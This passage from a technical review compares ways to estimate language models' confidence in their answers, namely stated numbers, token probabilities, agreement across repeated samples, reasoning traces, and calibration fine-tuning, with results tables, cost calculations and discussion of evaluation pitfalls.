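These results make some published comparisons hard to interpret. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve studies that used 15 methods based on token probabilities or repeated answers. For four of the methods, the studies didn't fully state the prompt used to obtain the score. A finding that stated confidence beats token probabilities could result from measuring the probabilities after a prompt that doesn't suit short answers.

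Stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of many answers, and giving a model the standard form instead of the first alternative raised its confidence by an average of 11.4 points, although both were right. Across all four sets, a right answer got only 5.6 points more than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. On TriviaQA, the wrong answer got about 2 points more than the right answer in its alternative form. A system that uses one model to check another's answers might therefore reject a right answer because its form is unfamiliar.

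Recalibration does not solve the problem if the prompt changes afterwards. Kim and Kang fitted isotonic regression to token scores from one prompt and applied it to scores for the same answers from another. The average Brier score was about 0.32 with both the bare question and the original prompt, compared with 0.196 and 0.170 when the correction was fitted under the matching prompt. That is worse than always stating 50%, which would score 0.25. A company that sets its cut-off during testing and later edits the prompt therefore needs to refit the correction on answers marked under the new prompt.

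## Reasoning models and repeated sampling

The small Qwen2.5 models in the audit did not reason at length, and agreement among ten samples separated their right answers from wrong ones twice as well as stated confidence did. For reasoning models, stated confidence could be the better choice. They can base it on their long reasoning, whereas each extra sample requires generating another full chain of reasoning.

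### One to eight samples from three reasoning models

Del and colleagues tested three open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its high effort setting, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Their 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice, cover mathematics, science, and a humanities group that includes law and business. Each reply could be up to 60,000 tokens long and had to end with an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.

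The researchers generated ten replies to each question and repeatedly drew $K$ of them at random. Let $\hat a$ be the commonest answer among the $K$, $m$ the number of replies that give it, and $c_i$ the confidence in reply $i$, divided by 100. Agreement is again $m/K$, and the other two scores are

$$\text{stated}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,a_i=\hat a}c_i,\qquad \text{combined}=\tfrac12\,\text{agreement}+\tfrac12\,\text{stated}.$$

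The table gives average AUROC over the three models.

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
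| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Del and colleagues compare the scores at equal numbers of samples and conclude that agreement lags behind stated confidence. Agreement does lag on these averages, at both two and eight samples. But stated confidence at eight samples is an average of up to eight numbers, so it no longer has the advantage of needing only one call. Someone deciding whether to sample repeatedly needs to compare stated confidence from one call with agreement across several samples.

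That comparison is less favourable to stated confidence. In science and the humanities, one number is about as good as agreement among five samples. In mathematics, five samples do better, and eight samples beat one number in all three areas. (The rows don't rate exactly the same answers, because taking the commonest of eight raised accuracy by about two percentage points in each area.)

The mathematics result depends heavily on AIME, a set of 60 competition problems that counts for a third of the average. On AIME, a single stated number had an AUROC of 0.664, against 0.900 for eight samples. Without AIME, the mathematics averages would be 0.737 for a single number, 0.712 for five samples and 0.742 for eight. The AIME figures are also very uncertain. gpt-oss-20b got about 96% of the problems right, so its AUROC depends on two or three wrong answers, and the reported uncertainty for its single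 stated number is ±0.21.

Part of the AIME result also comes from the prompt, which instructed the models to treat their answer as fixed and focus on their own signs of doubt, such as hedging and hesitation. In a separate comparison of prompts, simply asking for a confidence figure raised the mathematics average from 0.694 to 0.732, mostly because of AIME.

Law is a firmer exception because it has 1,101 questions. The models answered 47% of them correctly, and a single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.574. Agreement between two samples reached 0.614, and agreement among eight reached 0.668. On business questions, a single stated confidence did better than agreement among eight samples, with an AUROC of 0.792 compared with 0.763.

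Agreement between samples is a poor measure of confidence when a model repeats its mistakes. On the school problems in GSM8K, agreement among eight samples from Qwen3 had an AUROC of 0.597, compared with 0.671 for a single stated confidence. Taking the most common of the eight answers raised accuracy only from 95.4% to 95.7%, which suggests that the model repeated most of its errors on every run. Long reasoning may make this more common, since a model can resolve some of its uncertainty within one reply instead of varying its answer across replies. Del and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b at high and low effort, with the same total number of tokens, and found that agreement was a much weaker signal at high effort.

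### Two samples with their stated numbers

In each of the three areas, the combined score did better on average with two samples than either of its parts did with eight. The same was true on 14 of the 17 individual tasks. On the other three, which were law, AIME and GPQA Diamond (a set of hard science questions), it fell short by no more than 0.014.

With two samples, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so it sorts answers into two groups, and stated confidence can rank the answers within each group. Suppose two replies give the same answer with 90% and 80% confidence. The combined score is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.85=0.925$. If they give different answers, a program picks one at random, and if that reply stated 90%, the score is $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.90=0.70$. A matching pair scores below a differing pair only if its stated confidence is more than 50 points lower. This is rare because, as Wang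 and colleagues found, reasoning models seldom state low numbers. In effect, the combined score ranks answers first by agreement and then by stated confidence.

The exact weights given to stated confidence and agreement make little difference. Del and colleagues tried the whole range, from stated confidence alone to agreement alone, and AUROC was nearly constant except at the two ends. Six more samples raised AUROC by 0.042 in mathematics and about 0.02 in the other areas. Combining the two measures helped most in mathematics, where their rankings differed most.

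Del and colleagues tested only how well the combined score ranks answers, and the score is not a probability. Two matching answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, get a score of 0.95 even if only 70% of such answers are right. A system that needs probabilities would have to rescale the score using answers already marked right or wrong.

### Reasoning as a search through alternatives

When a model answers immediately and then states its confidence, its context contains only the question and its answer. If it reasons at length first, the context also contains the other answers it tried and its reasons for rejecting them. Reasoning may therefore produce within one reply the kind of alternatives that repeated sampling produces across several.

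In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model's confidence changed in a single case by interrupting its reasoning at every token and prompting it for an answer and a confidence level. The answer was always Cleisthenes, the Athenian statesman. Confidence rose when the reasoning mentioned that Cleisthenes had created the council of 500, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when the reasoning ruled Pericles out.

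If the alternatives matter, more reasoning should improve stated confidence even on questions where it doesn't improve the answer. Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this in *Read Your Own Mind* with DeepSeek R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They gave it 270 factual and mathematical questions and fixed the length of its reasoning. A program cut the reasoning off at the set length, or added the word "Wait" to make the model continue if it was about to stop early.

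Over all the questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 with no reasoning, 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning, and 0.88 with longer reasoning. Accuracy rose from 41% to 63% over the first few hundred tokens, mainly because the model solved more of the mathematics problems. The factual questions are therefore the better test. The table includes semantic entropy over ten short answers, which used about as many tokens as the middle row.

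| Score | Factual: accuracy | AUROC | Mathematical: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, about 220 tokens of reasoning | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten short answers | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

On factual questions, reasoning hardly changed accuracy but raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy still scored slightly higher. It also scored higher in mathematics, but that result is harder to interpret because the two methods were evaluated on very different sets of answers.

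Podolak and Verma go further and conclude that the model has no confidence to report until it has written out its alternatives. They gave only the reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o mini, and used the spread of its predictions for the answer as an uncertainty score. After about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. This shows that the reasoning contains enough information to explain most of the stated confidence's performance. It doesn't show that DeepSeek lacked that information beforehand, and some of GPT-4o mini's predictions may have come from its own training instead of the reasoning. An AUROC of 0.66 without reasoning is also well above chance, and Gemma 3 27B, which rated its TriviaQA answers without any reasoning, reached 0.71 from a signal it had stored just after the answer.

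### Taking parts of the reasoning away

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy can't explain all of this advantage. On the factual questions in NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and its ordinary counterpart 64%, yet GLM-Z1 had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

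In the three exceptions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. The researchers found that ordinary models tended to state 95% when their worked-out answer was among the options. When it wasn't, they could tell they had made a mistake, so they picked the nearest option and stated 85%. Reasoning models may benefit from the same hint in Del and colleagues' tasks. A single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.787 on multiple-choice mathematics but only 0.687 on GSM8K, where the model has to write the answer itself.

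To find out which parts of the reasoning matter, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit the reasoning written by the 32-billion-parameter model that Podolak and Verma used. They then asked the 32-billion-parameter model for an answer and a confidence rating based on the edited text.

| Reasoning shown to the model | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
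| Without the passage on its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives worsened the confidence estimates the most. ECE returned to about its level without reasoning, but AUROC lost only about half of its gain from reasoning on TriviaQA and less than a fifth on NonambigQA. Trying alternatives therefore explains most of the improvement in calibration and a smaller part of the improvement in ranking. The edited text still showed how much support the model had found for its answer, which may be enough to tell strong answers from weak ones.

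Ordinary models can also give better confidence estimates when their prompts include examples of long reasoning. Yoon and colleagues put three such examples in the prompt of GLM-4, the ordinary counterpart of GLM-Z1. On TriviaQA, its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796 and its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose by less than two points.

Yoon and colleagues used the same "Wait" method as Podolak and Verma, but applied it to reasoning that was already complete, and the added reasoning did not reliably help. Podolak and Verma's largest gains came from the first few hundred tokens. Once a model has considered the plausible alternatives, more text may only repeat them.

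### Evidence that reasoning models stay overconfident

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, got much less favourable results when they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions. The models typically stated more than 85% confidence, even when they were wrong. All four got over 90% right on two easier sets, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where their confidence looked reasonable. On SimpleQA, they got less than 40% right and were badly overconfident.

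Across the five sets, expected calibration error (ECE) fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −1 for Gemini. A model that always stated the same high confidence would produce this pattern. Claude's correlation was weaker, at −0.69, so its confidence probably responded more to how hard the questions were.

Mei and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of Claude and o3-mini. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about 5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose more.

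The researchers then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. With more reasoning, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This doesn't show that stated confidence became less useful for finding mistakes, because confidence in right answers may have risen even more, which would widen the gap between right and wrong answers. Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether stated confidence became more or less useful.

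Other evidence on effort is mixed. Two studies asked models for a range that should contain an unknown quantity. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no consistent benefit from more effort, and ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so at most 44% of the time. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), more effort generally improved the ranges but made very little difference for GPT-5.1. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that long reasoning can increase overconfidence, but they tested only 47 trick questions on Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model.

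Reasoning models seem to adjust their stated confidence to difficulty better when they can work out the difficulty from the question. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached. The models also stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers computed the real probability from US life tables. For five reasoning models, stated and real probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94, and ECE averaged 0.037. For the other six models, the figures were 0.48 and 0.150, although their guesses were almost as good. Those six included some much weaker models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Few questions allow a model to calculate its chance of being right.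 Over all six sets of questions in the study, the eleven models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

Some models give better-calibrated confidence after a second reading of their reasoning. Mei and colleagues gave the working to the same model in a new session and asked it to find flaws before rating the answer. In one example, a model had dated an art commission to 1961 with 75% confidence, when the right year was 1969. On the second reading, it found that it had guessed the date from the artists' biographies, and it lowered its confidence to 20%. This method reduced ECE for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude more overconfident. Del and colleagues tried a similar second reading with their open models and measured AUROC instead. The best version scored 0.738 in mathematics, barely above the 0.732 from simply asking for confidence in the original reply.

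### How ranking improves while confidence stays too high

The favourable and unfavourable findings are compatible because they mostly concern different properties, namely how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how closely it matches accuracy. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, a few hundred tokens of reasoning left average confidence at about 95% for right answers and lowered it to about 80% for wrong ones. If every right answer had 95% confidence and every wrong one 80%, with 63% of the answers right, AUROC would be 1 and ECE 0.33, much like scorer C in the earlier example. Real scores overlap, so the experiment's AUROC was lower, but the model was still overconfident about wrong answers. Correcting that still takes training that rewards calibration, or rescaling on marked answers.

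Yoon and colleagues found the same split when they edited the reasoning. After they removed expressions of doubt such as "maybe", the model stated either 95% or 65% on TriviaQA almost every time. Calibration got worse, but AUROC improved because the 95% answers were generally right and the 65% answers generally wrong. Expressions of doubt apparently help a model choose a sensible level of confidence without helping it pick out its errors. This fits Del and colleagues' finding that using a second reading to rate answers by the hedging in the reasoning gave the lowest AUROC of their six methods in all three areas.

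## Accuracy and cost of one extra call against repeated sampling

Each extra sample from a reasoning model uses about as many tokens as the first answer, while stating a confidence number adds only a few. The savings depend on the length of the answer and on how the model handles the request for confidence.

### The cost in tokens

This calculation assumes a 200-token question, a 20-token answer, a 30-token request for confidence and a 5-token reply such as "Confidence: 90". It also assumes that each token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads. Services usually charge more for written tokens because a model can process a prompt's tokens together but has to write its reply one token at a time. The totals include the answer, and the last three columns add 3,000 tokens of reasoning before it.

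| Method | Short answer: read | Written | Relative cost | With reasoning: read | Written | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 200 | 20 | 1.00 | 200 | 3,020 | 1.00 |
| Number in the same reply | 230 | 25 | 1.18 | 230 | 3,025 | 1.00 |
| Second call, one-token verdict | 450 | 21 | 1.85 | 3,450 | 3,021 | 1.21 |
| Second call that reasons again | – | – | – | 450 | 6,021 | 2.00 |
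| Ten answers | 2,000 | 200 | 10.0 | 2,000 | 30,200 | 10.0 |

For a short answer, the second call nearly doubles the cost, because the model has to reread the question and the answer. The service can avoid much of this expense by storing the activations for text it has already processed. Because a token's activations depend only on earlier tokens, they can be reused when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text. Suppose a reused token costs a tenth as much as a newly read one. The second call then costs 22 units for the 220 reused tokens, 30 for the request and 5 for the verdict, or 57 in total. The answer itself costs 300, so the combined cost falls from 1.85 to 1.19 times that of the answer alone, about the same as asking for a confidence number in the original reply. When the model reasons before answering, the ratio falls from 1.21 to 1.02.

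Reuse saves the most when the second call continues the same conversation. Moving the answer into a new user message, the remedy for overconfidence in a model's own answers, loses much of that saving because it changes the text before the answer. Leaving the reasoning out of the second call lowers the relative cost to 1.02 without any reuse, but the prompt then omits the alternatives considered and rejected in that reasoning.

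A one-token verdict also requires the model to answer immediately. A reasoning model may instead work through the question again, and another 3,000 tokens of reasoning double the total cost, even if the second prompt contains only the question and the answer. P(True) then has to come from a later token, because the first token is part of the reasoning.

Ten answers to one question can share the processed question. This reduces their relative cost from 10 to 4.6 for short answers but only to 9.9 with reasoning, where almost all the expense is in writing. (The service can write the ten answers at the same time, so the user need not wait ten times as long.)

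Free-text answers also need to be compared with each other. Ten answers form $10\times9/2=45$ pairs, and semantic entropy requires checking each pair in both directions. If each check takes the question and both answers as input, the 90 checks use 21,600 input tokens. If the judge costs as much per token as the main model, the checks would cost about seven times as much as the ten short answers, which is a good reason to use a small judge. A program can also reduce the number of pairs by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group of matching answers. It then needs nine pairs if all the answers agree, and all 45 only if no two do.

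### Results across models and tasks

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting wrong answers from four open Llama and Qwen models on 17 sets of questions and tasks, including summaries, computer code and calls to software tools. The best method depended on the task and the model, and the performance of stated confidence varied especially strongly. Methods with access to the model's internals could score higher, but did not do so reliably. Gathering the evidence often took up most of the running time.

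*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate figures for 21 methods on quiz questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and Python programs (HumanEval). Two sampling methods, Deg and EigV, ranked best on average over seven measures. Both compare sampled answers in pairs: Deg measures how similar the answers are on average, and EigV estimates, on a continuous scale, how many different meanings they have. The table gives AUROC for the larger model in each of two families, with EigV as the sampling method.

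| Model and task | Answer only: stated | P(True) | Sampling | With written reasoning: stated | P(True) | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, quiz | 0.731 | 0.858 | 0.757 | 0.741 | 0.695 | 0.882 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.593 | 0.640 | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.715 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B, programs | 0.658 | 0.636 | 0.483 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.449 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, quiz | 0.518 | 0.487 | 0.836 | 0.549 | 0.493 | 0.856 |
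| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 0.466 | 0.632 | 0.672 | 0.459 | 0.435 | 0.822 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programs | 0.468 | 0.530 | 0.614 | 0.529 | 0.481 | 0.601 |

Sampling had a higher AUROC than either way of asking for the two Llama models (1 and 3 billion parameters) in all twelve combinations of model, task and prompt. Asking did better for Qwen3-4B when the model answered without reasoning. A single P(True) call reached 0.858 on quiz questions, but the total probability of the answer reached 0.847 without an extra call. When the models wrote out their reasoning, sampling was clearly better on quiz questions and mathematics for both families.

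The results on programs are much less certain, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and the reported uncertainty on each AUROC is around 0.05. Qwen3-4B's sampling score was below 0.5 on these problems with either prompt, probably because correct programs vary so much.

The mathematics results without reasoning are hard to compare because the methods did not rate the same answers. For Qwen3-4B, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve was 0.31 for stated confidence and 0.04 for sampling. Sampling's AUROC was close to 0.5, so an area of 0.04 means that only about 4% of its answers were right. At that accuracy, even a perfect ranking would give an area of at most about 0.17, so the stated-confidence prompt must have produced more accurate answers. The results with reasoning don't have this problem.

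Sampling also looked weaker on the one large model in the study, DeepSeek-V3, where EigV had an AUROC of 0.573 on quiz questions, 0.685 on mathematics and 0.414 on programs. Ou and colleagues did not test stated confidence or P(True) on DeepSeek-V3, so we don't know whether either would have beaten sampling. But both methods worked better for the larger model in each family of small models, so sampling's advantage on the small Llama models may not hold for much stronger ones.

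With access to token probabilities, a developer may need neither a second call nor further samples. In September 2026 Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, tested a score that uses only the first meaningful token of a short answer. They took the probabilities of the 100 likeliest tokens at that position, rescaled them to add up to one and computed their entropy $H$. The score is

$$1-\frac{H}{\log 100},$$

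which is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. Over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions, its average AUROC was 0.820. Agreement in meaning with ten sampled answers scored 0.793, and stated confidence 0.700. The first-token score was significantly better than agreement in only three of the six combinations, so the fair conclusion is that it did as well with about an eleventh of the writing. Adding agreement to it raised AUROC by just 0.021.

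For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, however, stated confidence scored 0.774, higher than both the first-token score (0.772) and agreement (0.741). Scores from token probabilities may also be less useful when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In Ou and colleagues' overall ranking, the answer's total probability fell ten places when the models reasoned first.

In these comparisons, sampling works better for small models, especially when the model writes out its working and the answer is a number or a name. Asking the model how sure it is is more competitive when the model judges its own answers well, and on tasks with many different correct answers. Asking also takes much less computation when the answer is long.

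### Ninety-nine quiz questions for two newer models

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* compared the methods on newer commercial models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered 100 TriviaQA questions and stated its confidence in the same reply. In a second call, it gave a probability that the answer was true. The paper calls this P(True), but the score is a number the model wrote, so it is two-stage stated confidence. Finally, the model answered the question again in three more calls, and agreement was the share of these answers that matched the original.

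The researchers then checked every apparent error by hand. They found that the answer key or the matching program had marked four of DeepSeek's correct answers and three of Sonnet's as wrong. In one case, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. They also dropped a question about the origin of French fries because its answer is disputed. The check matters because marking correct answers wrong makes a model look overconfident.

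| Score | Calls, with the answer | DeepSeek Flash: ECE | AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the same reply | 1 | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Number from a second call | 2 | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 4 | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.144 | 0.790 |
| Average of the first and third scores | 4 | 0.032 | 0.973 | 0.075 | 0.926 |

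Stated confidence, the cheapest score, beat agreement by a wide margin for both models, but DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight. Each of DeepSeek's errors accounts for a ninth of its AUROC, so moving one error from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower it by 0.11. The gap of 0.19 between stated confidence and agreement could therefore come from two questions. The differences between the average and stated confidence alone are smaller, and their uncertainty ranges all include zero.

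Agreement was also at a disadvantage because a program compared the answers by their wording, so it could count two answers with the same meaning as different. This may explain part of Sonnet's poor result, though the paper doesn't measure how often it happened.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight appeared again in all three further answers. These include naming the wrong boxer and giving the wrong origin for the ambulance. Such errors limit how well agreement can do. A wrong answer with full agreement can at best tie with a right one, and AUROC counts a tie as half. If a model makes $W$ errors and $u$ of them have full agreement, then

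$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le 1-\frac{u}{2W}.$$

The limit is 0.778 for DeepSeek and 0.875 for Sonnet. DeepSeek's agreement score of 0.765 is almost at its limit, so repeated errors explain nearly all of its shortfall. Sonnet's score of 0.790 is well below its limit, so some of its right answers must also have had less than full agreement.

More samples can help catch some errors. If a model gives a certain wrong answer on 80% of runs, three further answers will all repeat it about half the time, but ten will do so only 11% of the time. If it gives the wrong answer on 99% of runs, even ten further answers will all repeat it 90% of the time. Sampling estimates how often the model gives an answer, so no number of samples can distinguish a well-learned mistake from a well-known fact if both come up equally often.

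Asking the model for its confidence can catch some of these mistakes, because it can give the same answer every time and still state 70% confidence. DeepSeek seems to have done something like this. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956, so even if the four repeated errors accounted for the whole shortfall from a perfect 1.0, they ranked on average below about 90% of the right answers in stated confidence. Four errors are too few to show that this is typical, and a firmly learned mistake can raise stated confidence too.

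### Coarse scores and ties

Comparing an answer with three further answers allows only four agreement scores: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Stated confidence is coarse too. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model gave only eight different confidence values, and it gave 95% in more than half of its replies.

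This leaves a developer with few cut-offs to choose from. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the labels gave 97.9% accuracy, and the next available cut-off rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. A developer who needed 98% therefore had to reject another sixth of the labels to gain the missing 0.1 percentage points.

Ties can also distort comparisons between methods. A coarse score fixes only a few points on the accuracy-coverage curve, and many published programs join them with straight lines. The last line is especially misleading because, by convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the system keeps no answers. Suppose 80% of answers have full agreement and 75% of those are right. Dropping answers from this group at random leaves accuracy at 75%, but the straight line rises to 100%. This adds $0.8\times0.25/2=0.10$ to the area under the curve, even though the score doesn't separate right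 answers from wrong ones within the group.

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared straight lines with steps, which raise accuracy only at a cut-off the system could actually use. The table gives averages for Qwen3-32B over four classification tasks. Cost is relative to predicting the label alone, and both sampling methods use four samples.

| Score | Area, straight lines | Area, steps | AUROC | Cost |
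|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 4.0 |
| Stated number | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 1.7 |
| Two guesses with a number for each | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 2.3 |
| Average of four stated numbers | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 6.8 |
| Probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 1.0 |
| Stated number with weighted digits | – | 0.736 | 0.670 | 1.7 |

Agreement drops from first place to last when steps replace straight lines. The area for the label's probability stays the same because it has hardly any ties. Steps slightly underrate coarse scores, because a system can often gain some accuracy by dropping part of a tied group at random. The study of DeepSeek and Sonnet avoids the problems of both steps and straight lines by averaging over every possible order of the tied answers. Agreement also ranks last here by AUROC, which treats ties in much the same way.

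The last row of the table shows a way to break the ties. When a model writes "95", it also has probabilities for the digits it could have written instead. If $P_1(d)$ is the probability of digit $d$ in the tens place and $P_2(d)$ its probability in the units place, the new score is the expected value of the number,

$$\hat c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P_1(d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P_2(d).$$

Suppose a model writes "95" for two labels. For the first, the tens digit was 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit was 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Weighting each digit by its probability gives a score of $87+4=91$. For the second, the tens digit was 9 with probability 0.98 and 8 with probability 0.02, and the units digit was 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Its score is $89.8+4.5=94.3$, so the two labels no longer tie. These scores are approximate because the probabilities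 for the second digit depend on which first digit the model wrote. GPT-3's trainers did something similar in 2022 when they averaged its most likely confidence levels.

On the film reviews, weighting the digits increased the number of distinct values from eight to 630, and the system could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Over the four tasks, weighting raised the stepped area by 2.3 percentage points compared with the plain stated number, and it matched the average of four stated numbers with a quarter of the computation. Anyone who already asks for a number and can see token probabilities can get this improvement without having the model generate any extra text.

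Most of the benefit comes from finer cut-offs. AUROC rose by only 0.009 and ECE stayed about the same. Asking for two guesses gave a higher AUROC and a lower ECE but took somewhat more computation. The test covered only classification, so the gain may differ for free-text answers.

### Sampling once, during training

A developer can also sample the extra answers before the model goes into use, and train it to state a confidence based on them. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They sampled ten answers to each training question and found the most common answer and its level of agreement. The target confidence was how often answers with that level of agreement were right. For example, if answers with 80% agreement were right 60% of the time, the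 target was 60%. Each model learned to give the most common answer and state the target as its confidence.

The table compares GPT-4.1-mini before and after training on three sets of questions together. The last three rows cover subjects it had not trained on.

| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exams) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
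| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA (quiz) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the gains in ranking did not come from better answers. These gains were large on familiar kinds of question, but on new subjects AUROC rose by only 0.04 to 0.06, and calibration on TruthfulQA got worse. Training the model further to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly raised AUROC on the new subjects a little more, to 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66.

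Converting agreement to accuracy requires answers marked right or wrong. When the researchers skipped this step and used raw agreement as the target, AUROC was about the same, but ECE on the three familiar sets was between 0.25 and 0.40. Raw agreement overstates accuracy, partly because models repeat mistakes, and the trained model reproduced that bias. A developer without an answer key can therefore still teach a model to rank its answers better, but not to state accurate probabilities.

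Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried a similar method on Gemma 3 4B, with a design fixed in advance, and got a negative result. Gemma answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, and the target confidence ranged from 5% if no answers were right to 95% if all ten were. A mistake that Gemma repeats every time therefore gets a target of 5%. Steyvers and colleagues' method, which bases the target on how often answers match, would give that mistake the same high target as a fact the model knows well.

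The training set included only the 1,107 questions on which Gemma's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers. After training, AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. Most of the remaining confidence targets were 95%, so Gemma could fit the training data well by always outputting 95%.

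Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 from the entropy of the answer's first token. Training with the same targets shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so learning the format alone does not explain the improvement. But accuracy still fell, to 49.7%, and Gemma almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence. About 22% of the answers with 5% confidence were right, and about 77% of those with 95% were, which implies an ECE of roughly 0.18.

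The two-valued scores probably come from the targets, since Gemma's ten answers were either all right or all wrong on 85% of the training questions. CalibSFT, the fine-tuning method for reasoning models, dealt with the same problem by drawing equal numbers of examples for each confidence value. Steyvers and colleagues added a little random noise to their targets. On TriviaQA, GPT-4.1-mini then used 81 different confidence values instead of 12, but AUROC and ECE did not measurably change.

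Cacioli presents 0.774 as a compressed version of the ten-sample score, which had an AUROC of 0.999. That comparison is misleading because the ten-sample score counted how many answers were right, which requires an answer key that nobody has when a model answers a new question. Agreement among the samples needs no key, so it would have been the proper comparison, and it would very likely have scored lower.

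Training a model once can take far less sampling than drawing repeated answers to every question in use. Cacioli sampled 20,000 answers to 2,000 questions. A trained model that answers each question once generates nine fewer answers per question than a system that draws ten, so it would make up for those 20,000 after about 2,200 questions, not counting the computation used in the training run. A developer who changes the model has to sample and train again, and users of a commercial model can train it only if its provider offers fine-tuning.
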